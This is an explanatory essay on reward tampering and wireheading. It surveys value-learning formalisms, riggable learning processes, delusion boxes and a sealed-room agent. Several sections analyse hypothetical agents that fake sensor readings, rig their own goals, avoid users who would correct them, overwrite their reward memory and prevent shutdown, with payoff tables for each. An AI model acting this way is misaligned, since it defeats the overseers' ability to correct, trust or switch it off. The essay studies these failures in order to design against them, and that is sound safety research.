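An agent that fills in unseen rewards with its own estimates still trusts every reward it sees. Researchers have also designed agents that treat a reward as evidence of what the designers want and can discount that evidence if something has interfered with the equipment.

The planner in Cohen's argument has a fixed goal, to maximise the rewards it receives, and is uncertain only about what causes them. A value learner is uncertain about the goal itself. It tries to maximise an unknown utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome, and uses rewards and other observations to work out which function is right.

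### Reward as evidence

Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, proposed a formula for such an agent. In slightly simplified notation, its choice of action at step *k* is

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{h}P_1(h\mid h_{<k},a)\sum_{U}P_2(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

Here *h* is a complete history, from the agent's first step to its last. *P*₁ is the probability that *h* will occur if the agent takes action *a* after the history so far, *h*₍<*k*₎. *P*₂ is the weight the agent would give to the utility function *U* after *h*, and *U*(*h*) is how good *h* is according to that function.

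Dewey's formula judges each possible future by the beliefs the agent would have at the end of it, not by its present beliefs. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that has to bring someone a sandwich, either at home or at work. Suppose that delivery to the right address is worth 1, that the drone gives each address a weight of 0.5, and that finding out where the person is reduces the value by 0.1. If the drone judged outcomes by its present beliefs, delivering to either address would be worth 0.5, and finding out first would be worth only 0.4. Under Dewey's formula, finding out first is worth 0.9, because in each possible future the drone delivers to the address it then believes to be right.

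The same feature gives the agent a possible reason to manipulate its own beliefs. For example, suppose a gardening agent's designers want either flowers or vegetables, and the agent gives flowers a weight of 0.7 and vegetables 0.3. Planting the right thing has a utility of 1, and planting the wrong thing has a utility of 0. The designers send a reward equal to the utility, but the agent can also seize the channel and hold its reward at 1. The table gives the value of each action to three agents.

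| Action | Reward maximiser | Value learner that ignores a seized reward | Value learner that believes every reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant flowers | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Plant vegetables | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Plant flowers and seize the channel | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Plant vegetables and seize the channel | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |

The reward maximiser seizes the channel and is indifferent to what it plants. The value learner that ignores a seized reward gains nothing by seizing the channel, and over two seasons it would lose by doing so. If it plants flowers and leaves the channel alone, it learns from the first reward what to plant next, so it expects 0.7 + 1 = 1.7. If it seizes the channel, it learns nothing and expects 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4.

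The last agent is also a value learner, but it behaves like the reward maximiser. If it plants vegetables and receives a reward of 1, it concludes that the designers wanted vegetables, even though it produced the reward itself. Whether a value learner tampers therefore depends on *P*₂, the rule that turns histories into beliefs about the goal. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) had already worked out when a value learner has a motive to influence what it learns, and described an "indifferent" agent that has no such motive.

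### A constraint in terms of the agent's beliefs

Designers are unlikely to foresee every action the gardening agent could use to seize the channel, so a list of forbidden actions would probably be incomplete. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes a constraint that doesn't require such a list.

Their agent takes one action, which leads to a state *s*, and receives one reward. A judge who has the true utility function *u*\* looks at the state and issues an inner reward ř = *u*\*(*s*). The agent sees only the observed reward

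$$r=d_s(\check r)$$

where the delusion function *d*ₛ has the same role as the corruption function described earlier.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. The first, *B*, is an ordinary predictive model. It gives the probability *B*(*s*|*a*) that an action leads to a state and the probability *B*(*r*|*s*) that the agent observes a given reward there. The second, *C*, concerns utility functions. It starts with a prior *C*(*u*), from which the agent can calculate how probable a reward should be if rewards are honest:

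$$C(r\mid s)=\sum_{u\,:\,u(s)=r}C(u)$$

The agent gives each candidate utility function a weight, and the probability that a state has utility *r* is the total weight of the functions that assign *r* to it. After observing a reward *r*, the agent discards every function that assigns the state a different number and rescales the weights of the rest. The remaining functions all assign *r* to the state, so the state's expected utility always equals the reward. Without a further restriction, this agent is just a reward maximiser.

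Everitt and Hutter illustrate the problem with a chess-playing agent that considers two utility functions. The agent can bring about a neutral or a lost position, and can also choose what its reward sensor reports.

| Utility function | Weight | Neutral position | Lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u*₁ | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| *u*₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The unrestricted agent loses the game on purpose and sets its sensor to 1. Only *u*₂ gives a lost position a utility of 1, so the agent becomes certain that *u*₂ is right and values this plan at 1. The neutral position has a utility of 0 under either function.

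The constraint allows an action only if *B*(*r*|*s*) = *C*(*r*|*s*) for every reward and every state that the action might lead to. This means that the probability the agent assigns to observing each reward must match the one implied by its beliefs about utility. If the agent loses and sets the sensor to 1, it is certain to observe a reward of 1. But under its beliefs about utility, that reward has a probability of only 1/3 in a lost position, so the constraint forbids the action.

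To see what this achieves, consider how much weight the agent expects a utility function *u* to have after the reward arrives. Only one reward, *u*(*s*), is compatible with *u*. If the agent observes that reward, the weight of *u* becomes *C*(*u*)/*C*(*u*(*s*)|*s*). If it observes any other reward, the weight falls to zero. The expected weight is therefore

$$B(u(s)\mid s)\times\frac{C(u)}{C(u(s)\mid s)}$$

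For a permitted action, *B*(*u*(*s*)|*s*) and *C*(*u*(*s*)|*s*) are equal and cancel out, so only *C*(*u*) remains. The agent can't expect its action to push its beliefs in any particular direction. Everitt and Hutter's theorem follows, since the value of a permitted action reduces to

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

Reward no longer appears in this formula. The lost position is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is less than 0, so the agent tries not to lose.

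The agent can still learn from the reward it actually gets. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change a person's belief about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. Tampering is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

The theorem requires *B* and *C* to agree wherever the equipment works, and at least one action to be permitted. To conclude that the agent also learns the true utility function, Everitt and Hutter assume that rewards arrive undistorted unless the agent deliberately interferes. Even then, the agent has no incentive to tamper but could still do so. For example, it could set its sensor to 0 in the neutral position, where it expects a reward of 0 anyway. The proof covers a single action and a single reward, and they left longer sequences to future work.

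Designers also need a way to make *B* and *C* agree. They could start with *C* and add a model of how each state of the equipment distorts the inner reward. Everitt and Hutter fear that this is too hard in most settings, and point out that designers who had such a model could tell the agent to maximise the inner reward. A more practical approach is to start with the agent's ordinary predictions in a few states where the designers know that the equipment works. In a lost position with a working sensor, the chess agent expects a reward of −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. These probabilities are the weights of *u*₁ and *u*₂. The neutral position would not help, because both functions assign it 0.

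Everitt and Hutter tried this in a simulation with ten utility functions and 20 states. Each state combined one of five situations with one of four kinds of sensor. Two well-chosen states with accurate sensors were enough to recover the prior. The reward maximiser always went to a state where the sensor was stuck at the maximum. Under most settings, the constrained agent's permitted actions led only to states with accurate sensors.

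The result also depends on which utility functions the agent considers. Under some of them, tampering is itself the goal, as when a state has high utility because its sensor is stuck at 1. Such a function is Cohen's proximal model written as a utility function. If it matches an ordinary utility function wherever the equipment works, rewards from working equipment can't distinguish the two. The constraint still prevents the agent from setting its sensor to 1 as long as the agent gives some weight to functions that predict a different reward. An agent certain of the tampering function would satisfy the constraint and tamper. Everitt and Hutter therefore look for classes of utility functions that don't depend on the state of the sensor.

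### Choosing which parent to ask

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) ask what makes a learning process safe, instead of restricting the agent's actions. They define a learning process ρ as a map from each complete history *h* to a probability distribution over reward functions, *P*(*R*|*h*, ρ). As in Dewey's formula, the agent picks the policy with the highest expected reward under whichever reward function it will have learned by the end.

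Their example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the first answer as final. They model this as a robot on a small grid that can collect money, worth 10 under the banker reward function, or a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor reward function. The money is one square north of the robot and the stethoscope is one square south. The father is one square west and the mother is two squares east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. If the robot asks neither parent, it assigns each reward function a probability of one half.

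Suppose the robot knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor".

| Plan | Reward function at the end | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother, then take the money | Banker | 10 − 5 × 0.1 = 9.5 |
| Ask nobody and take the money | Half banker, half doctor | 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 |
| Ask the father, then take the stethoscope | Doctor | 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.7 |

The robot asks its mother because her answer gives it a goal that is easier to satisfy, though it learns nothing from that answer. If "banker" were already settled as the right answer, the robot could go straight to the money and get a reward of 9.9. The detour to ask her lowers that reward by 0.4, but the learning process switches to the banker's reward function only after the robot has asked.

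If the robot knows that both parents will say "doctor", it avoids them and takes the money, expecting a total reward of 4.9. Under the doctor's reward function, it gets −0.1, but it could have got 0.9 by fetching the stethoscope.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the reward function that it expects to learn, averaged over what might happen. A process is unriggable if, after any partial history *h*ₘ, the average

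$$\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\sum_R P(R\mid h_n,\rho)\,R$$

is the same for every policy π. Here ξ is the agent's prior over possible environments and *h*ₙ is a complete history. When the robot knows that its parents disagree, the average is the banker's reward function if it asks its mother and the doctor's if it asks its father, so the process is riggable.

A stricter condition is that the agent should have no influence at all on which reward function is right. A process is uninfluenceable if some fixed rule η assigns reward functions to environments, and the history only helps the agent find out which environment μ it is in:

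$$P(R\mid h_n,\rho)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi)$$

The same question to a parent can meet both conditions, one of them or neither, depending on what the child believes.

| The child's belief | Riggable? | Influenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | No | No |
| Each parent gives either answer with equal probability, independently of the other | No | Yes |
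| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Yes | Yes |

In the second case, the parents are equally likely to say "banker", so the child can't expect to steer the result by choosing whom to ask. But if the parents disagree, the career the child becomes certain of depends on which parent it asks. No fixed rule that assigns a single career to that environment could agree with both outcomes. On the grid, the robot asks its father because he is nearer, and expects a reward of 5.2. If the mother's answer is the correct one, it gets 2.45 on average, while a robot that asked her would get 5.0.

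An agent can also exploit an unriggable process more deliberately. In another example from the same paper, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally gets a reward for winning. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins. The reward for a white victory still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

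Riggable processes can lead to losses that are certain under every reward function. Suppose that asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1 and that walking carries no penalty. A child who knows that the parents disagree still asks her, because it then gets 10 − 1 = 9 rather than the 1 it would get as a doctor. Yet asking her is worse by 1 whichever career is right. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy accept such a certain loss.

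Their remedy uses a counterfactual. If people tell an agent to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour, it can write the reward itself. If they tell it to maximise the reward that someone would have written had nobody switched it on, putting its own message in the envelope gives no evidence of what that reward would have been. On the grid, the designers choose a default policy of going to the mother, and the correct reward function is whatever she would say if the robot followed that policy. A robot that already knows her answer doesn't need to visit her, so it goes straight to the money for a reward of 9.9.

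Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if people can modify a learning process while the agent is running, the process will almost certainly be riggable. An uninfluenceable process requires designers to decide a great deal in advance.

### Two routes from action to reward

The robot rigs the choice of its reward function, while the agent with the sheet of paper feeds a false reading into an unchanged reward function. Everitt and colleagues distinguish these cases with causal influence diagrams in their work on reward tampering. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent the rewards it tries to maximise, and circles represent all other variables. Solid arrows run from causes to effects, and dotted arrows show what information the agent has when it decides.

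An agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if, in a causal diagram, a path of arrows runs from one of the agent's actions through that thing to a reward. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a robot that should bring diamonds, not rocks, to a goal area. Three paths lead from its actions to its reward.

| Path | Example |
|---|---|
| Action → world → reward | The robot brings a diamond to the goal area |
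| Action → reward function → reward | The robot changes the program so that rocks count as well |
| Action → sensor → input to the reward function → reward | The robot tapes a picture of a diamond to its camera lens |

The designers want the robot to use only the first path. The second is tampering with the reward function, and the third is tampering with its inputs. The agent can have an incentive to tamper in one of these ways only if the corresponding path exists, but the path doesn't guarantee the incentive. For example, if the program already gave every state the maximum reward, the robot would gain nothing by changing it.

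To remove the incentive to change the program, designers can have the agent judge all future states by the reward function it has now. A standard agent at step *k* maximises the first sum below, and an agent that optimises its current reward function maximises the second:

$$\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\qquad\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Suppose a robot's reward function gives +1 for each diamond in the goal area and −1 for each rock, and the robot could change it to give +1 for rocks too. With one diamond and three rocks in the area, the changed function would give a reward of 4, so a standard agent would make the change. An agent that optimises its current reward function would still judge the area by that function, which gives 1 − 3 = −2, so it has no reason to change it.

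A robot's present reward function may be wrong. In Everitt and colleagues' example, the function at first rewards collecting rocks, and a user corrects it if the robot passes by. A robot that anticipates how the correction would change its behaviour avoids the user, because once corrected it would stop collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues propose instead a robot that plans as if it would always follow its present reward function, although it will actually follow whichever one the user installs. This robot has no reason to avoid the user or seek them out.

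These conclusions require the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people or other agents could read the reward function, the agent might change it to persuade them that it would cooperate. The reward function must also depend on the state of the world and not on the reward settings. Otherwise, changing the settings could itself be rewarded.

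Optimising the current reward function does not prevent an agent from tampering with its inputs. If the program counts diamonds in the camera's image, the robot's current reward function already scores a picture of a diamond as highly as a real one. Cohen's agent with its sheet of paper would still have the same incentive.

For this case, Everitt and colleagues develop Bill Hibbard's suggestion to apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of to the image. A robot that remembers taping a picture to its lens should still believe there is no diamond in the goal area, so the picture would earn it no reward. The designers then need a reward function that is correctly defined over the robot's beliefs. The robot also needs observations that reveal where the diamonds are, or its beliefs may not represent them at all.

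### How the formalisms fit together

Much of the difference between these approaches is notation. In Armstrong and colleagues' framework, the learning process can depend on anything in the history. Everitt and colleagues' framework splits the history into data, which the agent uses to learn the reward function, and states, which the reward function evaluates. A learning process that uses only the data produces the same agent in either framework. The agent treats what the user really wants as another hidden fact about the environment.

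Everitt and Hutter's constraint is closely related to unriggability, since both prevent the agent from predicting which way an action will push its beliefs about the goal. The constraint does this by forbidding some actions under a given learning rule. Making the learning process unriggable instead changes what the agent would learn from its actions, without restricting them.

| Approach | What prevents manipulation | What designers must supply |
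|---|---|---|
| Dewey | Nothing, unless the learning rule does | A rule from histories to utility functions |
| Everitt and Hutter | A ban on actions with predictable effects on beliefs about utility | A prior over utility functions that matches the agent's predictions of honest reward |
| Armstrong and colleagues | A reward function that depends only on the environment | A rule from environments to reward functions, or a default policy |
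| Everitt and colleagues, current reward function | Judging the future by the present reward function | A reward function, and people to correct it |

### Means that look like ends

A value learner can also go wrong when nobody has tampered with anything. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) opens with the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. Her choice is the same whether she enjoys vegetables, which makes them an end, or dislikes them and eats them for her health, which makes them a means. In the second case, the assistant would help her more by finding a healthier ice cream.

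Marklund and colleagues define two quantities for each state. Its reward *r* is how good it is in itself, and its value *V* is how much reward one can expect from there on, relative to the long-run average. A learned reward function conflates the two if, apart from its scale and zero point, it equals

$$(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V$$

for some β above 0 and up to 1. One might expect a small β to do little harm, since an agent that gets some credit for useful steps should still take them.

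The counterexample has three states. The common state has a reward of 0, and an agent that tries to leave it usually fails. If it succeeds, it reaches the means, which has a reward of −1. It can stay there as long as it likes or move on to the end, which has a large reward, and then return to the common state.

Suppose the end is worth 20 and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with probability 0.01. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the learned reward function is correct except that it gives the means +1 instead of −1. Under this function, a full round earns 21, or about 0.21 per step, but staying at the means earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays at the means forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed minimum β, however small,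 the same thing happens if the end is valuable enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

Potential-based bonuses, described earlier, also reward an agent for reaching promising states, but the agent loses the bonus when it leaves and gains nothing by staying. A conflated reward function rewards the agent again at every step it stays there.

A common way of learning rewards from people's choices produces this kind of error. A person compares two short clips of behaviour, and the learning program treats the clip they prefer as the one with more reward. But people also consider what is likely to happen after a clip ends. Marklund and colleagues show that if each comparison is between two single moves from the same state, and there are enough comparisons to connect all the states, the program learns *V* instead of *r*, up to a constant. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the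 two.

Marklund and colleagues find a similar pattern in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. A reward function learned from human feedback gave a high reward for going up the ladder, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder that gets credit whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. It might keep prompting these short successes and never cure the patient, because a cured patient would stop coming.

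Their theorems about severe misalignment cover only the three-state example, and they expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real systems. The ladder is still good evidence that the problem can occur in practice, because the agent only had the wrong model of how people's choices depend on what they want. It didn't interfere with its reward function or its inputs.

### The link between evidence and goal

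Every value learner needs a model of how rewards depend on the true utility function. An agent can learn that dark clouds precede rain because it observes both, but it never observes the true utility function, so it cannot learn this model the same way. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the designers have to specify the model themselves.

Suppose a sheet of paper showing 0.90 covers the camera, and the agent receives a reward of 0.90. Under one rule, the reward is no evidence about the goal, because the paper blocked the view of the box. Under another, it is evidence that the designers value having 0.90 in front of the camera. Both rules fit the same history, so the ambiguity between Cohen's distal and proximal models remains, but it is now in the agent's rule for interpreting its rewards rather than in its model of them. The agent could be uncertain about the rule too, but it would then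 need a further rule for learning which one is right.

A common proposal is to derive the link from the assumption that people are more likely to take an action the better it serves their goals. Everitt and colleagues object that this assumption does not describe data the agent has tampered with. A mistaken link may also lead the agent to dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

The counterfactual approach avoids part of the problem. The agent tries to predict what reward function people would install if it followed a harmless default policy. This is a question about cause and effect, and the agent may be able to answer it by studying how people behave. But it might then ignore a correction that people make only because it departed from the default policy. Everitt and colleagues suggest an agent that plans as if its learning process will never change but does not resist when people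 change it. If the process begins to cause trouble, people can replace it with one that always returns the current reward function.

Whichever rule the designers choose, they must still define its terms. Armstrong and colleagues point out that if a robot is to learn its goal by asking a parent, somebody has to specify what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". If the definitions are careless, the robot might be able to play itself a recording of its mother's voice saying "banker".

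## Which link of the physical chain is the reward

Designers who define "parent" for a robot have to connect the word to something in the physical world. The robot has to make a similar connection for the number it receives as its reward. If the robot is part of the world it is trying to understand, the arrival of that number is also a physical event somewhere in its computer. The robot could have an accurate description of its camera, wire and computer and still not know which event in them is its reward.

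### What AIXI leaves out

AIXI can express part of this problem because its hypotheses are programs, which may simulate cameras and computers. One program might output the number in a simulated camera's image as the reward, while another might output the number in a simulated memory cell.

None of the programs AIXI considers can contain AIXI itself, because no single program can complete the calculation over all programs that AIXI uses to choose an action. AIXI can therefore simulate a computer with a memory cell, but it cannot identify that computer as the machine that makes its decisions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind and body. AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. Its reward also comes from outside any physical description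 it could give of itself.

*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) considers an obvious repair in a dialogue with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. A scanner reports the state of each transistor in an agent that approximates AIXI. The agent could learn how its hardware works and predict the scanner's next reading. But its formula has no term for damage to the machine, so it would still plan as though its later actions will follow from that formula and an intact memory, and it might drop an anvil on its own computer to find out what happens.

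Xia suggests teaching the agent to avoid anvils by lowering its reward a little whenever it starts to lift one. Bensinger replies that the agent would learn what its trainers punish, which may differ from what would destroy it. It might ignore a danger the trainers overlooked, and it might notice that the punishments stop when nobody is near the button.

Some readers of the post were not convinced. One pointed out that small children would also kill themselves by such mistakes if their parents didn't watch them. Another imagined an agent whose program runs on several machines that share data. When somebody destroys one machine, the agent can no longer see or act there, so it could learn to protect the others without first losing all its data. This is a good reply for an agent with spare machines, but an agent with only one has no partial loss to learn from.

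### A world and a rule for reading it

Bensinger wants agents' hypotheses to have two parts. One describes the physical world without mentioning what the agent perceives. The other, a bridge hypothesis, specifies which part of that world produces the agent's data and how. For example, the physical part may include a transistor at a high voltage, and the bridge hypothesis may specify that the agent registers a high voltage there as a 1.

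For reward, one can write such a pair as (*W*, *b*), where *W* describes how the state *s* of the world changes and *b* reads the reward off that state. Under a prior that favours short programs, its starting weight is

$$r_t=b(s_t),\qquad w(W,b)\propto 2^{-\ell(W)-\ell(b)}$$

where ℓ is again length in bits. Complexity can move from one part to the other. If the rewards are 0.1 too low every evening, a pair can attribute this to a camera that reads badly in dim light, or to a rule that subtracts 0.1 in the evening. An agent that accepts the first explanation might buy a lamp, while one that accepts the second has no reason to.

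Two rules can also pick out the same memory cell for different reasons. Suppose an agent's program runs on an old computer for three steps. Before the fourth step, the designers move the program to a new computer and leave the old one on, with its last number still in memory.

| Step | Cell in the old computer | Cell in the new computer | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | – | 0.41 |
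| 2 | 0.43 | – | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.40 | – | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

A place rule defines reward as the number in the cell at a particular address on a particular chip, while a role rule defines it as the number in whichever cell the agent's program reads as its reward. The two rules make the same predictions for the first three steps, but at step 4 the place rule incorrectly predicts 0.40.

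An agent's choice of rule could affect its behaviour before the move. If it believes the place rule and learns that the designers plan to scrap the old chip, it has a reason to stop them. If it believes the role rule, it has no objection as long as the new computer works equally well. The agent cannot work out which rule is right from its history up to step 3.

A preference for short programs does not clearly settle the matter either. Picking out one cell from a million takes about 20 bits. The role rule has to describe the program that reads the cell. That takes few bits if the agent's model of the computer already includes a list of running programs, and many if it doesn't. AIXI could not state the role rule exactly, because the rule would have to describe AIXI itself, which no program can compute.

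Bensinger's follow-up article, *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, concedes that such rules are awkward. Somebody has to decide how heavily to penalise a complicated rule compared with complicated physics, and a rule that suits one set of sensors may fail when the agent's hardware changes. However, an agent cannot drop the rule. Data serve to change hypotheses, and without a link between the two the agent would learn nothing from its data. The article mentions one possible way out, updateless decision theory, which does away with hypotheses that an agent revises as data arrive, but Bensinger says he doesn't understand the theory well enough to judge whether it helps.

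### From the camera to the agent's code

Once an agent finds that covering the lens changes its reward, it can test the later links in the chain the same way. If it sends a false signal down the wire or writes a number into the memory cell, the resulting reward refutes the camera model.

An agent would be mistaken to conclude that its reward is the number in the camera's image. If it were certain of this, it would hold a paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens and might let the wire fray. When the wire failed, its reward would change, and it would discover that the image had affected its reward only through the signal the wire carried.

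For an agent that plans, the last link in the chain that can count as the reward is the point where the number enters its calculation. Editing the code that reads the memory cell can change the reward, but editing the code that adds up predicted rewards only changes which actions the agent will take later. The agent judges this second kind of edit like any other action, by the rewards it expects to follow. If an edit would make it settle for low rewards, its current calculation therefore counts that edit as a loss.

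### Why the agent would not simply rewrite itself

In the Hear This Idea interview, Fin suggests that the agent could rewrite its own code. Cohen first replies that this would not change the number the camera captures. His reply is correct under the proximal model, but it doesn't explain why the agent would keep believing that model. Writing a number into a memory cell is an easy experiment, and the agent has the same kind of reason to try it as it had to cover the lens.

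If the agent instead believes its reward is the number in the memory cell, Cohen says it would also have to prevent a shutdown. Whether he is right depends on what each model predicts about later rewards.

Suppose honest work earns 0.8 a day for 1,000 days. If the agent overwrites its memory cell, people notice and switch off the computer after one day, unless the agent can stop them. The table gives the expected totals if the agent also keeps working for as long as it runs.

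| Model | Honest work | Overwrite the cell | Overwrite the cell and prevent shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward is the number in the camera's image, until shutdown | 800 | 0.8 | 800 |
| Reward is the number in the cell, until shutdown | 800 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Reward is the number in the cell, even after shutdown | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The second row supports Cohen, since overwriting the cell is a terrible plan unless the agent can also prevent the shutdown. The third row challenges his claim that no model makes the edit alone nearly optimal. The agent has no data from any time when its computer was off, so its history fits both rows. A comment under *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* makes the general point that a complete bridge hypothesis should specify which physical states produce no data, but an agent cannot correct a mistake about its own death afterwards.

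An agent could get around this by treating itself as one computer among many. It would see other programs stop working when somebody cuts the power, and expect the same to happen to its own. Bensinger argues that a person can reason this way about brains and drugs, but AIXI cannot, because it has no grounds for thinking it is like the machines it observes. Cohen's conclusion may hold even in the third row, because people who switched off the computer would probably clear the cell too, and the agent would have to stop them.

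Shutdown may also be uncertain. If people switch the computer off at the end of each day with probability *q*, the expected total over *n* days from overwriting the cell is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}(1-q)^t=\frac{1-(1-q)^n}{q}$$

With 1,000 days left, this exceeds the 0.8*n* from honest work only if *q* is below about 1 in 2,150. With five days left, it does so if *q* is at most about 1 in 9. A short horizon may therefore deter an agent from a takeover, but it makes the small, quick edit more attractive because the agent has less to lose when people find out.

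Fin suggests that a long-lived agent might still make the easy edit first and secure the computer afterwards. Cohen replies that people would shut the agent down if they noticed, and that what happens before the effects are recognisable matters little strategically. An unnoticed edit could still matter to the designers, since their judgements would no longer reach the agent.

Fin's last suggestion is that the agent could erase its memory of every reward below 1. Cohen knows of no model that fits the past data and under which this would be worthwhile. A planner maximises the rewards it predicts, so deleting records of past rewards may distort its predictions but brings it no new reward.

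### The delusion box

An agent that can write to its own memory cell controls the last link of the chain. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied an idealised version of this control called a delusion box, which is any mechanism that lets an agent change its inputs just before they reach it.

At each step, the agent's action has two parts. One part acts on the world, which returns an observation *o*ᵉ. The other is a small program *d* that the box applies to that observation:

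$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t)$$

If *d* leaves its input unchanged, the agent sees the world as it is. The agent can instead write a program that replaces some or all of what it would have seen. Ring and Orseau considered four kinds of agent, all modelled on AIXI but with different aims.

| Agent | Aim | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | As much reward as possible | Sets the reward to 1 and leaves its other observations alone |
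| Goal seeker | Observations that satisfy a fixed goal, as soon as possible | Produces those observations itself |
| Prediction seeker | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge seeker | Observations that rule out as many possible environments as it can | Does not use the box consistently, because its own output tells it nothing about the world |

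For the reinforcement learner, let *P* be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least *P* per step. Not using it is worth at most *P* r̄ + (1 − *P*), even if the agent would earn the maximum reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

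With r̄ at 0.8, this is a probability of about 0.83. The goal seeker may need a much lower probability. Its utility halves with every step it waits, so if faking success takes three steps and real success takes ten, a probability above 1 in 128 is enough.

The reinforcement learner can still observe the world because it has to replace only its reward. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to replace their observations too, so they can no longer observe the world. Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement learner's use of the box to human drug use, but point out that the agent can still reason.

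They then let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the code can only be the original or that of a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output 0. The original agent can give itself a reward of 1 at every step while its code is intact, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent that aims only to preserve its code. This fits Cohen's reply to Fin, because an agent that controls its own reward has little to do except protect that control. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker face a harder problem because they need information about threats and must give up the box to get it.

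Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. It is the only one of the four agents that behaves as designed when a delusion box is available. But it resists the box because its goal is knowledge, which the box cannot supply, and designers usually want something else. A knowledge seeker has no reason to make paperclips or satisfy a customer unless doing so teaches it something.

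Most of the paper's results are informal arguments. They also assume an agent that has already explored enough to assign a high probability to the box's existence, which leaves out the inference that Cohen's argument describes. Hibbard's reply, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, proposes scoring the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its inputs, as described earlier. This requires an accurate model of the world, but Hibbard argues that an inaccurate one leads to simpler disasters anyway, just as a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

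### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes sealing an agent in a room with an operator and having it care only about rewards that arrive before the operator leaves. The paper notes that the room alone is not enough, because the proposal also depends on what the agent takes its reward to be. The agent might believe its reward is the number the operator gives, which nobody can change after the door opens. Or it might believe its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, in which case it could try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later tamper with that memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit the agent's history.

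Their solution is a prior that penalises the second kind of model. Each world-model is a program that runs in two phases. During an episode, while the door is shut, the program must output the observations and rewards using only ℓ cells of working memory. Between episodes it can use unlimited memory but cannot output anything. The prior weight of a model is proportional to

$$\beta^{\ell},\qquad 0<\beta<1$$

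so every additional cell reduces it.

A model in which reward depends only on the room can wait to simulate the outside world until after the episode, when using memory carries no penalty. If reward depends on what the agent's actions will cause outside, the model must compute those events before it outputs the reward, which takes additional memory cells. With β at 0.1, five additional cells reduce a model's weight by a factor of 100,000. If the two models make the same predictions about what actually happens, later evidence can't make up for that reduction.

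The agent also plans with the single most probable model, rather than averaging over all of them, so it ignores unlikely hypotheses that AIXI might test. At first, it sometimes hands a whole episode to a human mentor to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that these episodes become rare and that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

They call a model benign if the reward it predicts matches some feature of the real world that does not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in that episode. Their safety theorem is

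$$\lim_{\beta\to0}P\big[\text{from some episode on, the agent's chosen model is always benign}\big]=1$$

The proof needs several assumptions:

- The true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's hypotheses, with a weight above zero.
- Any model that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory during an episode than the true model does.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the agent.

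The assumption about memory is the weakest part. To support it, Cohen and colleagues examined a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. Among agents that scored above the median, memory use increased with the size of the environment. They present this only as a sign that researchers can test the assumption. It is weak evidence that a model must be larger to include an accomplice outside the room, especially if the accomplice's part can be described very briefly.

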